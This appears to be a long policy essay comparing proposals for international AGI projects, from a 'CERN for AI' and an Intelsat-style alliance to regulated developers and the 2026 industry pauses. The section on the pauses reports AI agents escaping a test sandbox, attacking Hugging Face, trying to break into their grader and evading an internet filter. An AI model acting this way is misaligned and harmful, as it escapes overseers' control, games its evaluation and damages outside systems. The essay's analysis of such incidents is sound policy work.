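|---|---|---|
| Stanford HAI's institute | Research and training | None |
| Hassabis's "CERN for AGI" | Coordinate safety research | None |
| Centre for Future Generations' European laboratory | Build European models | Adds one |
| Brundage's civilian project | Pool the work of companies and countries | Removes those that merge into it |
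| Hogarth's Island | Build AGI in isolation | Leaves one |

### The European plans

The most detailed European version is *Building CERN for AI*, from the Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank. It proposes a laboratory controlled by its member countries, which would at first be EU and EEA states and trusted partners such as the United Kingdom, Switzerland and Canada. One board of independent experts would oversee its mission, and another would oversee how it expands and releases its systems. The laboratory would be a Joint Undertaking, a type of research body that the EU can set up under Article 187 of its treaty.

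*EU needs a CERN moment* estimates that the laboratory would cost €30 billion to €35 billion over three years, about a third of the EU's entire seven-year research programme. At about €11 billion a year, this is still less than a tenth of what Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta each plan to spend in 2026, on average. Hiring would also be difficult, because 55 per cent of top AI talent is in just the United States and the United Kingdom, according to a study cited in *Why the Commission must think bigger on CERN for AI*. The Centre hopes that a few famous scientists would attract others, as happened at the British and American AI safety institutes.

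The Centre's report *CERN for AI* proposes a laboratory to help Europe catch up. It says that Europe needs more investment to "compete in the market" for general-purpose models than any single European company can afford. It also calls for trustworthy AI and argues that Europe cannot rely on foreign companies to provide it. These may be good reasons to build the laboratory, but building it for them means entering the race.

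The European Commission has used the comparison more loosely. Its president, Ursula von der Leyen, had promised a European AI Research Council that would pool resources as CERN does. At the Paris AI summit in February 2025 she announced a €20 billion fund for AI gigafactories, very large computing centres for researchers and companies, and likened them to CERN. That November the Commission launched a pilot of RAISE, a network meant to help European scientists use AI, with about €107 million, roughly a three-hundredth of the Centre's estimate. RAISE isn't meant to build a frontier model, and a commentator in Science|Business accused the Commission of playing with words. The complaint hardly matters for the problem of racing, because neither the gigafactories nor RAISE would merge any developers.

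### How CERN works

In December 1949, the French physicist Louis de Broglie gave a speech proposing the multinational laboratory that became CERN. Seifert, in *All sounds good except when you look*, counts almost four and a half years from that speech until all twelve founding states had ratified the convention. These states were neighbours on good terms, and none had to close a laboratory of its own. At the same pace, a treaty proposed in October 2026 would be fully ratified in early 2031.

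Each member state has one vote in CERN's council, whatever its size. Contributions depend on national income, so Germany pays about a fifth of the total and small countries pay very little. CERN's convention forbids work for military purposes and requires the laboratory to publish its results or make them generally available. Physicists from all over the world come to use its machines.

MAGIC would need rules nearly opposite to CERN's. It would vet its findings before sharing them, even with researchers from member states, and divide its scientists into groups that know little of each other's work. Hausenloy and colleagues worry that if MAGIC published a way to get the same ability from a smaller and more predictable model, a developer elsewhere could apply the method to the largest existing model and produce something far more powerful. A laboratory with CERN's duty to publish would have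 to release such a method.

CERN has never had the right to stop anyone else's work. Its first large accelerator started up in 1959, and Brookhaven in New York had a slightly more powerful one running the next year. The Soviet Union built its own machines at Dubna and Serpukhov. West Germany, a founding member of CERN, opened an accelerator laboratory in Hamburg. Fermilab, near Chicago, discovered the top quark in 1995, ahead of CERN. CERN's founders intended it to compete, and pooled their money so that Europe could keep up with the two superpowers in physics.

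Hausenloy and colleagues cite CERN as an organisation that controls a technology by keeping the equipment in one place. This is largely true today. Congress cancelled a larger American collider in 1993, Fermilab closed its main collider in 2011, and no other laboratory now reaches the energies of CERN's Large Hadron Collider. But CERN holds this position because of high costs and shrinking budgets, and no law protects it. CERN runs on little more than a billion Swiss francs a year. Individual AI companies spend more than a hundred times as much, so high costs have not limited AI development to one laboratory.

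An AI laboratory that copied CERN's constitution and built its own frontier models would therefore add a developer without removing any. The extra racing pressure might be small at first, because a European laboratory two years behind the leaders would give them little reason to hurry. If the laboratory caught up, as its supporters hope, the pressure would grow because the leaders would have another close competitor.

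### Safety research that everyone can use

A public laboratory might still help by lowering the cost of safety for developers. It could study how to test models, detect deception or keep control of a system that misbehaves, then publish the methods for every developer to use. *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2025) applies the economic concept of a public good to AI safety. A public good is one that a person can use without leaving less for others and that its producer can't easily withhold from anyone. Companies tend to invest too little in such goods because their rivals benefit without paying, which is why governments fund basic science.

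In the earlier example of companies A and B, a merger helped by lengthening A's one-month lead. Publishing safety research doesn't change that lead, but it shortens the five-month delay that safety work causes. If the new methods cut the delay to three weeks, A can do the safety work and still finish first. If they only halve it, A finishes six weeks behind a careless B instead of four months behind. Some developers might accept the shorter gap but not the longer one, so even halving the delay could change what they do.

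This argument differs from the one for a monopoly because the race would continue, and the aim is to make it easier for developers to be careful while competing. It doesn't require a ban, China's signature, or trusting a single organisation with AGI. But the expected benefit is also smaller, because a developer that finishes its safety work a month sooner can use the month to release its model sooner.

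How much the research could help companies depends on which part of safety work burdens them most. Published methods can spare each company the work of inventing its own, but they can't eliminate the weeks that testers need with each new model or make up for an ability that a company decides to withhold. The laboratory would also need powerful models to study. It could get access from the companies, which would make it dependent on their cooperation, or train its own, which would require a budget like the European one and make it a frontier developer itself.

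Some safety research also makes AI more useful, which speeds up the race. Researchers concerned with safety helped develop the technique of training language models on human ratings of their answers, which made the models better at doing what people asked and helped make ChatGPT a successful product. So the laboratory would have to depart from CERN's rule of publishing its results and hold some back, as Hausenloy and colleagues want MAGIC to do.

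*A CERN for AI is a distraction* objects that governments might found a laboratory instead of agreeing on limits. It points out that in the ozone negotiations, political agreement came first and made room for the technical work. The essay supports a CERN for AI if it comes with a pause and brings Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI into one project. Otherwise, it favours an inspection agency like the one for nuclear energy. The objection is reasonable where ministers have limited time and like to launch new institutions. But safety research can proceed before governments agree on limits, and a cheap, reliable test for deception would be useful to both inspectors and companies.

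## The case for a project run by an alliance: the Intelsat model

An American project would leave US allies as customers for whatever it built, while a worldwide laboratory would need almost every state to sign. William MacAskill, a philosopher at Forethought, proposes something in between in *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026). The United States would run a joint project with a few democratic allies, who would have real influence over a small number of decisions. He calls it "Intelsat for AGI", after the organisation that built the first global network of communications satellites. It is the most concrete plan for a single project, with shares, voting rules and a draft treaty in plain English. MacAskill counts a system as AGI only if it can do essentially all economically useful tasks more cheaply than people can, however expert they are.

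### Why an alliance

MacAskill compares his project with three alternatives.

| Alternative | What an alliance might do better | What it might do worse |
|---|---|---|
| US-only government project | Limit any one country's power, gain legitimacy, share benefits, perhaps build a larger lead from pooled resources | Decide slowly and lose the lead, make bureaucratic mistakes, leak secrets through its many members |
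| Regulated private companies | Create a monopoly that reduces racing, bring in government security | Concentrate power, reduce innovation |
| UN-led global project | Get started at all, concede less to authoritarian states, avoid deadlock in the Security Council | Gain less legitimacy, leave China out and so risk a race or a conflict |

He thinks most of the benefit comes from two features. One is a monopoly on developing AGI, even a short one, which would let the project slow down during an intelligence explosion, when he believes pauses of just a few months could be "hugely valuable". The other is a barrier against the leading country becoming a dictatorship. He argues that an alliance should be safer than a single democracy because each member fears domination by the others and will insist on checks. Few democratic leaders want to be dictators, so the typical leader in a group is also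 less dangerous than a single leader picked at random. But this last argument assumes that the leaders decide together. In his design, the United States runs the project day to day, so the American president's character still matters most.

MacAskill holds all this tentatively. He worries that, compared with well-regulated companies, the project he proposes would be very unusual, might make bad decisions and could concentrate power. In a footnote to the newsletter version of Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI*, he adds that he has become more hesitant since he first wrote the proposal. He now gives more weight to the possibility that an intelligence explosion driven by software alone would be fairly muted, and that companies would solve alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals people intend) for ordinary commercial reasons. Both changes weaken the case for any single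 project, since developers would be less hurried and have less to gain by skipping safety work. He does not currently plan to pursue the research further, but published it in case some event suddenly makes governments want an international project and they need a good design quickly.

### Members, money and the ban

The nine founders would be the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, which already share intelligence as the Five Eyes, and the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, which are essential to the chip industry. MacAskill leaves out Taiwan, although it makes most of the world's advanced chips, because he wants China to consider joining. Taiwan or China could buy a share later as an ordinary member. He admits the list is unjust to most of the world's population but defends it as perhaps the only version Washington would accept.

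Countries that stay out of the project but stop training frontier models would be "in good standing". They would receive some of the project's equity, cheap but restricted access to its models, the right to trade in AI products and a promise that members won't use AI against their sovereignty. Members would refuse all AI-related trade with other non-members. A country outside the project would therefore have something to lose by racing, though China might still decide that racing was worth it.

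The project would hire one or more companies, such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind, to develop the models. Under the draft treaty, member countries would ban anyone else from using more than 10²⁷ calculations to train a model without the project's approval. That limit is a thousand times MAGIC's and about fifty times the number used to train GPT-4, so the ban would affect only a handful of developers. The project could change the limit as methods improved.

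MacAskill also wants training runs perhaps three or ten times larger than anyone would otherwise attempt. At the growth rate that Epoch AI measured up to 2024, a threefold increase would put the project eight to ten months ahead of schedule, and a tenfold increase about a year and a half. Forethought considered the same plan of speeding up first and slowing down later for a merged American project. MacAskill favors it because he expects far more safety work to be possible once AI systems can do research. He thinks people could control such systems, or pay them, even if they were imperfectly aligned.

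The plan depends on someone deciding to use the time gained by not racing. The draft treaty doesn't list a pause in training among the major decisions that need allied support. A responsible scaling policy, which could set conditions for stopping, would need two thirds of the votes. Except where that policy required a stop, the United States could decide on its own to continue.

### The voting rule

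Votes follow equity, which MacAskill divides like this:

| Holder | Share of equity | Votes |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 52% | Yes |
| The other eight founders together | 15% | Yes |
| Countries in good standing | 10% | Unclear for non-members |
| Later buyers | 23% | Countries only, not companies or individuals |

Ordinary decisions need a simple majority, so the United States can win them alone. Major decisions include choosing the company that develops the AI, limiting the goals it may give the system, deploying a model and releasing its weights. These need two thirds of the votes and the agreement of six of the nine founders. The United States must be one of the six, because nobody can reach a majority of the equity without it. Any four founders can block a major decision, even if together they own only a few per cent. The Five Eyes countries would therefore need one more founder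 to agree, and the four chip-supplying countries could block them.

The condition on votes is less clear. If every share carried a vote, the United States would need another 14⅔ percentage points. The other founders have 15 in total, so it would need nearly all of them or support from outside the founding group. But companies and individuals can buy equity without getting votes, and the draft treaty doesn't specify whether their shares still count towards the total. If private investors bought the entire 23 per cent and the project didn't count their shares, the United States would hold 52 of 77 votes, or 67.5 per cent, and could meet the two-thirds condition alone. It could also do so before the sale began, when the project would probably choose its developer. It would lose this ability if other countries bought more than one of the 23 points, because 52 of 78 is exactly two thirds.

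It is similarly unclear whether the shares reserved for countries in good standing carry votes. The treaty lists influence over decisions as a benefit members get beyond what non-members receive, which suggests that non-members don't vote. If these shares are excluded as well, the United States would have 52 of 67 votes, or 78 per cent, and other countries would have to buy more than 11 points to bring it below two thirds.

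Only the condition on founders would then restrain the United States. MacAskill includes it in his proposal, but the draft treaty requires only two thirds of the vote share. If governments signed that text and ignored the non-voting shares, the United States could choose the developer, release the weights and amend the treaty by itself. The omission is probably a mistake, since MacAskill says that many of his specifics are sure to be wrong. The allies' lawyers should make sure the treaty includes the condition, which would take one sentence to add.

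Weighted voting is common where powerful states contribute most of the money. Forethought's *An overview of some international organisations, with their voting structures* (2026) finds that weighted voting makes powerful states more willing to join but exposes weaker members to exploitation. The International Seabed Authority, set up to prevent conflict over deep-sea mining, refused to weight its votes, and the United States never joined. The overview is a rough note, based on about 20 hours' work and partly on conversations with language models, but it supports MacAskill's guess that the United States would not accept one vote per country.

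### Kill switches and split weights

A voting rule would not restrain the United States if it could seize the data centres, so MacAskill adds two technical safeguards. Half of the project's computing power would be in the United States and the rest in other founding countries. The leaders of all the founding countries would also have access to kill switches, so if the United States tried to seize the project after building AGI, its allies could shut down the data centres.

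MacAskill doubts that Washington would tolerate this. He describes an alternative from Lukas Finnveden, in which each founder owns a fixed fraction of the chips and can destroy only its own. If ownership matched the founders' equity, the eight allies could together destroy about 22 per cent of the computing power. That would hurt the project but leave the United States with most of the computing power.

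The other safeguard protects the model weights. The project would encrypt them and give each founder a part, so that nobody could unlock them unless two thirds of the founders agreed. MacAskill suggests a method such as Shamir's secret sharing. In practice, engineers would usually split the short key that unlocks the file. They would choose a random polynomial of degree five whose value at zero is the key, and give each of the nine founders a different point on the curve. Any six points determine the curve and therefore the key, while five reveal nothing about it. (Six allies could also unlock the weights without the United States, which Washington might notice.)

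Splitting the key protects a stored model, but to run the model, the project must have usable weights on its chips, and half of those chips would be in the United States. So it is doubtful that either safeguard could hold against a determined American government.

### How Intelsat worked

In the early 1960s the United States was losing the space race but led in communications satellites. Two days after Yuri Gagarin's flight in April 1961, President Kennedy asked his aides how to win, and a global satellite network was among the suggestions he accepted. The telephone company AT&T already wanted to build one. According to Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), AT&T's design was probably the fastest route to an international system, but it needed expensive ground stations and gave the company little reason to serve poor countries. Washington wanted influence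 in those countries, so in 1962 Congress created COMSAT, a private company with three presidential appointees on its board, and told it to build a global network with other nations.

Nobody had pressed the United States to share. European governments considered threatening to build a rival system, but realised they lacked the technology and bargained as a group for the best terms they could get. The first agreement opened for signature and came into force on 20 August 1964 (UK Foreign Office, *Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System*, 1966), two years after the Act of Congress. Negotiators moved quickly because there were few of them and they left the hardest questions for a later agreement.

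Votes depended on expected use of the network, and the United States began with 60.1 per cent, according to Forethought. (Forethought also reports that newcomers could hold at most 17 per cent of the votes and that the American share could never fall below 50.5 per cent, which implies a starting share of nearly 61 per cent.) On fourteen kinds of important decision, the United States needed another 12.5 per cent. Canada, Australia and Japan had only 8.5 per cent between them, so the United States needed some European support. If members still disagreed after 60 days about a budget, a contract or a launch, the United States needed only another 8.5 per cent, which those three countries could supply, so the Europeans could delay such a decision but not prevent it. In practice the members took most decisions unanimously.

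Intelsat launched its first satellite in April 1965 and reached every continent in 1969, in time to broadcast the moon landing. Its members began negotiating the permanent agreement that year and settled the text in May 1971. The agreement took effect in February 1973 and capped the American vote at 40 per cent, however much the United States used the network. It also took management away from COMSAT, with a transition until 1979, and made it easier for members to set up regional systems.

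The Soviet Union set up a competitor, Intersputnik, in 1971, but it stayed small. Intelsat kept a near-monopoly on international satellite communications for over a decade. It then lost much of its business to regional satellites and fibre-optic cables, and the end of the Cold War removed the US government's political reason for supporting it. Intelsat became a private company in 2001.

### What carries over to AGI

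MacAskill copies Intelsat's small founding group, weighted votes, competing contractors and temporary first agreement. Intelsat's history gives some reason to think that such an organisation can start quickly, keep the United States interested and still give its allies influence. It is also a small precedent for a monopoly choosing a slower technology. Congress chose COMSAT over AT&T, and Intelsat used high-orbit satellites, which were less developed than AT&T's but could serve the whole world. The government did this for influence and military convenience, so it is little evidence of whether an AGI project would slow down for safety.

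The most important difference between Intelsat and an AGI project is that a communications satellite gives its owner no power over the other members. If the United States had seized Intelsat's satellites, its partners would have gone back to undersea cables. A country in sole control of AGI might become strong enough to ignore everybody else. In a companion note, MacAskill considers whether the first AGI project could become a de facto world government.

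The allies could accept poor terms in the 1964 Intelsat agreement because it promised renegotiation and all sides expected Europe's technology to catch up. MacAskill's draft treaty is also temporary, with permanent terms due within five years of AGI or in 2045, whichever comes first. But the American advantage might be greatest just after AGI arrives. In that case, the allies would negotiate permanent terms when they had the least to bargain with. Forethought's report acknowledges that the United States may be less willing to trade away later influence if it expects its dominance to grow.

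The United States depends on its allies more for AGI than it did for Intelsat. It built Intelsat's satellites itself and controlled the rockets. According to Forethought, a 1965 White House directive prohibited launches from the United States of communications satellites outside Intelsat, and Europe had no launcher of its own until 1979. For AGI, the United States needs chip-making machines from the Dutch company ASML and chips from TSMC in Taiwan. Allies therefore start with more bargaining power than they had in 1964, though they may take longer to agree.

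Secrecy is also harder in an alliance. Intelsat gave its members free access to all its inventions and technical data, which would be reckless with AGI. In a discussion of *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance*, a reader objected that keeping the technology from spreading through a multilateral project would be "hard, if not impossible". The reply proposes having few members, imposing strict security on contractors and sharing only encrypted pieces. It adds that countries inside the project would have less reason to develop their own frontier AI and perhaps publish it. That is a fair answer about motives, but data centres in several countries would still give spies more places to attack than a project in one country.

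### Confining only the most dangerous capabilities

In a companion note, Forethought's *International AI projects should promote differential AI development*, MacAskill argues that banning all frontier training outside the project would be too broad. He is most worried about AI that can do AI research, because it could turn a controllable system into superintelligence very quickly and a small lead into a decisive one. He would give the project a monopoly only on training runs that are both above the computing threshold and aimed at this ability, chip design, or something as dangerous as engineered pathogens. Companies could still build and sell other advanced systems.

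MacAskill describes two ways to enforce this. Companies could apply for permission to do large training runs, which the project would grant if it trusted them and they accepted oversight. Or, with no permit system, a law could make it illegal to train a large model that meaningfully improves the automation of AI research. He considers permits more restrictive and the law riskier, and his draft treaty uses permits. The project could audit a model at intervals during training or place supervisors inside the company. He compares the rule to the law on fraud, which courts enforce even though nobody can define every case in advance.

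Governments would also pay for abilities that help people cope with rapid change, such as forecasting, policy analysis and finding agreements that benefit both sides. They could use grants and prizes, or promise to buy a system that meets a given standard. MacAskill hopes companies would resist this arrangement less than they would a full ban, and that countries outside the project would have less reason to race if they could use most of what AI offers.

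He admits that the project might miss a dangerous capability, or that someone might retrain a permitted model to do prohibited work. A reader of the note objects that it is hard to define what counts as AI research. The objection is serious because writing and testing software is a large part of that research and also one of the most valuable things companies sell. Anthropic has already said that it met its own threshold for AI-accelerated research, so the rule might forbid the next version of products that customers already use. If governments could define the research clearly, though, companies would compete to sell ordinary products while one project handled the step where haste is most dangerous. This would remove much of the racing pressure and require far less merging.

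### Why the United States might accept

MacAskill's first inducement is shared costs, and he expects the largest training run to cost $1 trillion by the end of the decade. But the founders invest in proportion to their equity, while the countries in good standing get their equity free. If the project sold every other share at the same price, the United States would pay about 58 per cent of the cost for 52 per cent of the profit. Cost-sharing would help a government that couldn't raise the money alone, but it is a poor reason for the United States to join if it expects AGI to be enormously profitable.

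Talent and chips are better reasons to form an alliance. Foreign researchers may refuse to help the United States dominate their own countries, and some Americans who would avoid a US government project might accept strict security in an international one. MacAskill thinks this recruiting advantage would matter more if AI researchers disliked the sitting president. The allies could also give the project priority for chips and refuse to supply countries that kept racing.

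The threats are more speculative. The allies could withhold chips and machinery, sell them to China, forbid their citizens to work on American projects or close their markets to American AI. MacAskill also mentions cyberattacks, strikes on data centres and war. The threat to withhold machinery is the most credible, since ASML has no competitor for the machines that print the most advanced chips. But the machines and chips that American companies already own would keep working, and Washington could retaliate by withholding the American parts that ASML's machines contain. Taiwan, which could do the most immediate damage, isn't in the founding group.

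The allies could also threaten to build AGI themselves, through what MacAskill calls an "Airbus for AGI". *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (2025), from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, argues that a group of "bridge powers" could develop advanced AI together, and also cites Airbus, along with CERN. Airbus did break the American hold on large airliners, but it started in 1970 and did not deliver more aircraft than Boeing until 2003. A threat to build AGI that slowly would worry the US government only if AGI were decades away.

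MacAskill replies that the threats may not need much credibility because the allies ask for so little. Intelsat supports this, since the United States chose to share it without any serious threat. But four allies who want a veto over the deployment of AGI, and perhaps a switch that turns off American data centres, are asking for more than Intelsat's members did. If Washington negotiated those powers out of the deal, it could easily accept the remaining terms, but the allies would have a share of the profits and very little control.

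MacAskill thinks the project is likelier if American leaders expect an intelligence explosion, because they may then concede a lot for allied help, and the allies' threats become more believable. He considers it more probable overall that leaders will expect AI to matter about as much as electricity, in which case they will care more about sharing costs and see little need for such an unusual project. But leaders who expected an intelligence explosion would also have the strongest reason to keep AGI for themselves, and he doesn't show why the allies' help would outweigh that reason.

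An unsure government could commit more gradually. Belfield (2025), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes a US-led partnership between allied governments and companies that begins with a pilot project and expands if the pilot goes well. The partnership would take in the remaining projects in its fourth phase and seek agreements with adversaries in its fifth. The United States would risk much less at the start than under MacAskill's treaty, but companies outside the partnership would still be racing until the fourth phase.

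## The case for several regulated developers

In the earlier example, merging companies A and B let them do five months of safety work and still finish four months before company C. A law requiring both companies to do this work would achieve almost the same result without a merger. A would finish four months before C, and B would finish three months before C. But B could overtake A by secretly skipping the work, so somebody would have to check that both companies did it.

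In their Forethought note on a merged western project, published in December 2024 and updated in March 2025, Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson lean towards having several regulated developers. They think a merger would remove less racing than it seems to, partly because teams inside one organisation can race each other too. They also compare the merged project with several decently regulated companies, whereas its supporters usually compare it with unregulated ones.

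### Regulation instead of a merger

One proposed rule would require a central body to approve any training run meant to produce a significantly more capable model. The companies would keep their staff and customers, but none could get far ahead of the others without permission.

They also want to stop the leading company from getting so far ahead that the others can no longer compete. The government could oversee how the leader trains and uses its models, and require it to sell cheap access to systems nearly as good as its best. It could also make the leader sell its competitors the weights of models trained with a tenth of the effective computing power of its best one. Effective computing power counts better methods as well as more chips. At the growth rates Epoch AI has estimated for methods and chips, it increases tenfold in 10 or 11 months, so any competitor that bought the weights would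 be less than a year behind.

This last rule would leave the leader less time for careful work, because competitors could buy last year's model. The government would therefore need to control the pace of training as well. Selling the weights would also give spies more places to steal them from.

### Competing to be safer

Competition can also make companies more careful. According to Forethought, companies have reason to look for faults in each other's systems and to publish safety research that makes them look responsible. They may also build safer products, to the extent that customers want them and can tell which products are safer. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) calls this a "race to the top" and says that Anthropic has tried to start one since its founding.

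In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own safety tests on the other's models, although Felstead points out that they tested only models that had already been publicly released. In September 2026 Anthropic promised to let outside evaluators work inside the company with access like an employee's, and OpenAI soon made the same commitment.

Neither measure delays a release by much. Anthropic's promise to pause regardless of what its rivals did could have delayed releases far longer, and the company withdrew it. Competition seems to encourage safety work that outsiders can see and that takes little time. It probably does less to reduce dangers that would affect everyone, because few customers will pay extra for a model that is less likely to escape human control when the whole world shares the benefit.

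### How sure Hadshar and Davidson are

*Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* tentatively concludes that merging the western developers is "probably net bad", because it would concentrate so much power. It argues that the benefits would probably be modest, since regulation could deal with much of the domestic racing and China would probably speed up in response to a merger. But the paper calls all this very uncertain, and its firmest claim is that nobody should be confident that merging would be good. It argues that doing either arrangement well matters much more than which one is chosen. A single project could be accountable or answer to nobody, and regulation of several companies could prevent disasters or just waste their safety researchers' time.

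Forethought lists what would show that the best guess is wrong:

- Only a single project can protect its model weights well enough.
- Regulation is very unlikely to reduce harmful racing between western companies.
- China speeds up less than the United States does, so a merger lengthens the American lead.
- Someone finds a reliable way for a single project to sell advanced AI widely and prevent a coup.
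- The danger from AI takeover, or from the spread of world-ending technologies, outweighs the danger from concentrated power.
- A really good single project becomes achievable, or the achievable versions of several projects turn out to be bad.
- Merging is more or less inevitable anyway.

Hadshar and Davidson's case for several developers depends heavily on how they weigh the risk of AI takeover against the risk of concentrated power. They put the risk of catastrophe from misaligned AI below 10 per cent. They say that many people's estimates are higher and that they haven't modelled the trade-off. Suppose a merger halved this risk but added five percentage points to the chance of a permanent dictatorship. If the risk of catastrophe were 8 per cent, the merger would cut it by four points, less than the five points it added to the risk of dictatorship. If it were 50 per cent, the merger would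 cut it by 25 points, and the case for merging would be strong.

One reader who commented on the note objected that concentrated power is a danger only if people still control the AI, so the argument depends on a low estimate of the chance of losing control, which its authors never worked out. Another compared each project to a draw from an urn that contains some catastrophic AI systems. If five projects each had an independent 10 per cent chance of disaster, the chance of at least one disaster would be 41 per cent, as with stolen weights. This is a serious objection if a single such system could do irreversible harm. But the companies use similar methods, so they would probably succeed or fail together, and a merged project would also draw from the urn many times because it would train many models.

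Readers also asked which regulations Hadshar and Davidson had in mind and what Washington could realistically pass. The note has no detailed answer, though its best guess relies on regulation working. Hadshar and Davidson concede that both arrangements need the US government to do a good job. A government that can't regulate five companies may not be able to run one project well either. One reader gave up drafting a similar analysis after concluding that the Trump administration would put somebody careless in charge.

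### Spreading the ownership

Bostrom set out much of the early case for collaboration, but he has since developed a plan that leaves AGI with private companies. In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, Bostrom (2025) proposes that one or more corporations develop AGI, with shareholders worldwide. The plan also includes protection against expropriation, stronger corporate governance, a government framework for responsible development, and whatever international agreements prove desirable and feasible. He describes the model as "basically the status quo", or something the status quo imperfectly approximates. He doesn't hold it with great conviction, but wants people to be able to compare it with the alternatives.

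Bostrom claims that the model, though very imperfect, has advantages over plans based on the Manhattan Project, CERN or Intelsat, especially if AGI is close. He thinks it is more inclusive, more practical and better suited to what the participants want. Foreigners would have no stake in the result of a Manhattan Project, but they could buy one under this model. A new CERN or Intelsat would need a treaty, while this model would use companies and stock markets, which already exist. *Open global investment comparisons and critique* reports Bostrom's related argument that existing property norms are well tested in practice.

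Buying a stake would still be expensive. At the valuations Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking in autumn 2026, a 1 per cent stake in each would cost about $34 billion in total, more than many governments could afford. Such a small holding would also give its owner very little say in when to stop a training run.

Shared ownership might reduce racing a little. A foreign government with a large holding in an American developer would lose money by sabotaging it. An investor with equal stakes in every developer would gain little when one took customers from another, and would lose everything in a catastrophe. But managers who own shares mainly in their own company would still want to win. Restraint would have to come largely from the government framework, so Bostrom's plan depends on good regulation, as Hadshar and Davidson's does.

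### The pauses of 2026

In July 2026, about 1,200 of OpenAI's AI agents escaped from the closed environment where the company was testing their hacking skills. Hundreds of them attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, and tried to break into the system that was grading them. *AI Pacing Agreements*, by the law firm Holland & Knight, calls this the first time that a big AI developer has verifiably lost control of its own model in a formal test. Anthropic also disclosed that its models had broken into other companies' systems.

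OpenAI and Anthropic then stopped some of their work, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* and a Press Trust of India report, all from August and September.

| Company | What it stopped | For how long |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for models it meant to release | Two weeks |
| OpenAI | Its largest planned run of this kind | Until 28 August |
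| Anthropic | Higher-risk reinforcement learning | Several weeks |
| OpenAI, in September | All other training, testing and use with tools of its most capable models | Until it was confident in additional safeguards |

OpenAI announced the September pause after an agent in training got past an internet filter and queried an outside chatbot. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, then reported that the company had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within the limits OpenAI set for it.

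These decisions are good evidence that a company can stop while its rivals continue. OpenAI held back a nearly finished product, though no law or merger forced it to. Supporters of a single project can answer that both companies stopped only after their systems had attacked somebody. Most of the pauses were also short. A two-week pause is shorter than company A's one-month lead over B, so a company could pause that long and stay ahead even in a close race. It is much harder to stop for five months because of a worrying test result, before anything has gone wrong.

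The pauses also did not bind other developers. In the model in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026), one developer that almost stops its research achieves about a quarter of the safety gain from a rule binding all three developers.

### Pacing the frontier

On 12 September, Amodei argued that the whole industry should slow down. He wrote that AI had been advancing drastically faster since the summer because it was helping to build its own successors. Hugging Face had convinced him that a more capable swarm could do enormous damage, perhaps within 6 to 12 months. In 2023 he had seen little point in slowing down, because researchers could learn little about the dangers from such weak models. He now thinks "even an extra year or two" for alignment research could greatly reduce the risk.

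Amodei proposes three steps:

1. Every frontier company takes in outside evaluators, who check whether it keeps its safety commitments and report incidents.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with help from their governments.
3. Democratic governments try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify it.

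Training would continue, but companies would have to take enough time to make their models safe. In Holland & Knight's example of the second step, a model that can break into software at a certain rate must pass specified alignment tests before its developer goes further. Companies could also agree to limit the computing power used in training, or the use of AI to improve AI.

Miller (2026) reports in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind endorsed variations of the proposal within hours. Lawfare reports that at least one leading developer has said it would expect to slow down or pause if others near the frontier verifiably did the same. These statements suggest that companies might accept a common rule, though a company can easily promise to stop on a condition that nobody has met.

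Governments were less willing. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Trump refused to slow down because "whoever wins AI wins". The Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, called the proposal an attempt to hold back China's AI and preserve an American monopoly.

In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, the political scientist Dave Karpf (2026) agrees with Amodei that commercial incentives can start a race to the bottom. But he doesn't want the industry to police itself, and notes that Amodei's own company, Anthropic, is winning the race. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* argues that strict rules would favour established companies because new ones couldn't afford to comply. It also questions whether the evaluators would be independent, and says that Anthropic is paying one of them, Accenture, $1 billion over five years.

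Amodei had already replied to the charge that regulation protects incumbents. In Fortune's *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a DMV for AI* (2026), he says that Anthropic tries to propose rules that slow frontier companies and help smaller ones, often by exempting companies below a certain revenue or training budget. A post in The Code/X Archive, apparently also his, similarly says that the plan in the "Pacing the Frontier" letter, at least as Anthropic would carry it out, would slow the very best models without slowing developers who are catching up.

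That answers much of the complaint about incumbents, but if the rule slowed A and B while C continued at full speed, C would close its nine-month gap. C would come under the rule at the frontier if it were American, but not if it were Chinese. A domestic rule therefore depends on the country's lead over foreign holdouts, just as a national project does.

### Why the companies cannot simply agree

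The Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, forbids competitors to make agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts judge most agreements by the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits to competition against the harm. They condemn some agreements outright, including those to fix prices or restrict output. An agreement among several companies to slow their development of better models looks a lot like a restriction of output.

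The law firm Holland & Knight thinks a safety argument is unlikely to save an agreement from antitrust law if a court sees the agreement as purely a restriction of output. It cites a 1978 case in which the Supreme Court rejected an engineering society's defence that it had banned competitive bidding because cheap work would endanger the public. The firm suggests that companies would face less legal risk if they agreed to invest jointly in safety research while each set its own timetable, but this would leave the pressure to race unchanged.

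Felstead examines a scheme by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett in which developers pause when any of them finds a dangerous capability, and resume once they have adequate safeguards. The legal risk depends on who tells the developers to pause.

| Version | How it works | Antitrust risk |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary pause | Each company decides for itself, under public pressure | Low, since there is no agreement |
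| Pausing agreement | The companies sign a contract to stop together | High |
| Shared auditor | Each company signs separately with one auditor, who tells all of them to stop if any model fails | Uncertain, but better if the tests are objective |
| Legal requirement | The government orders the pause | None |

Felstead thinks OpenAI's promise to stop competing with a careful project and start assisting it might be unlawful, because the two companies would have to agree on the details.

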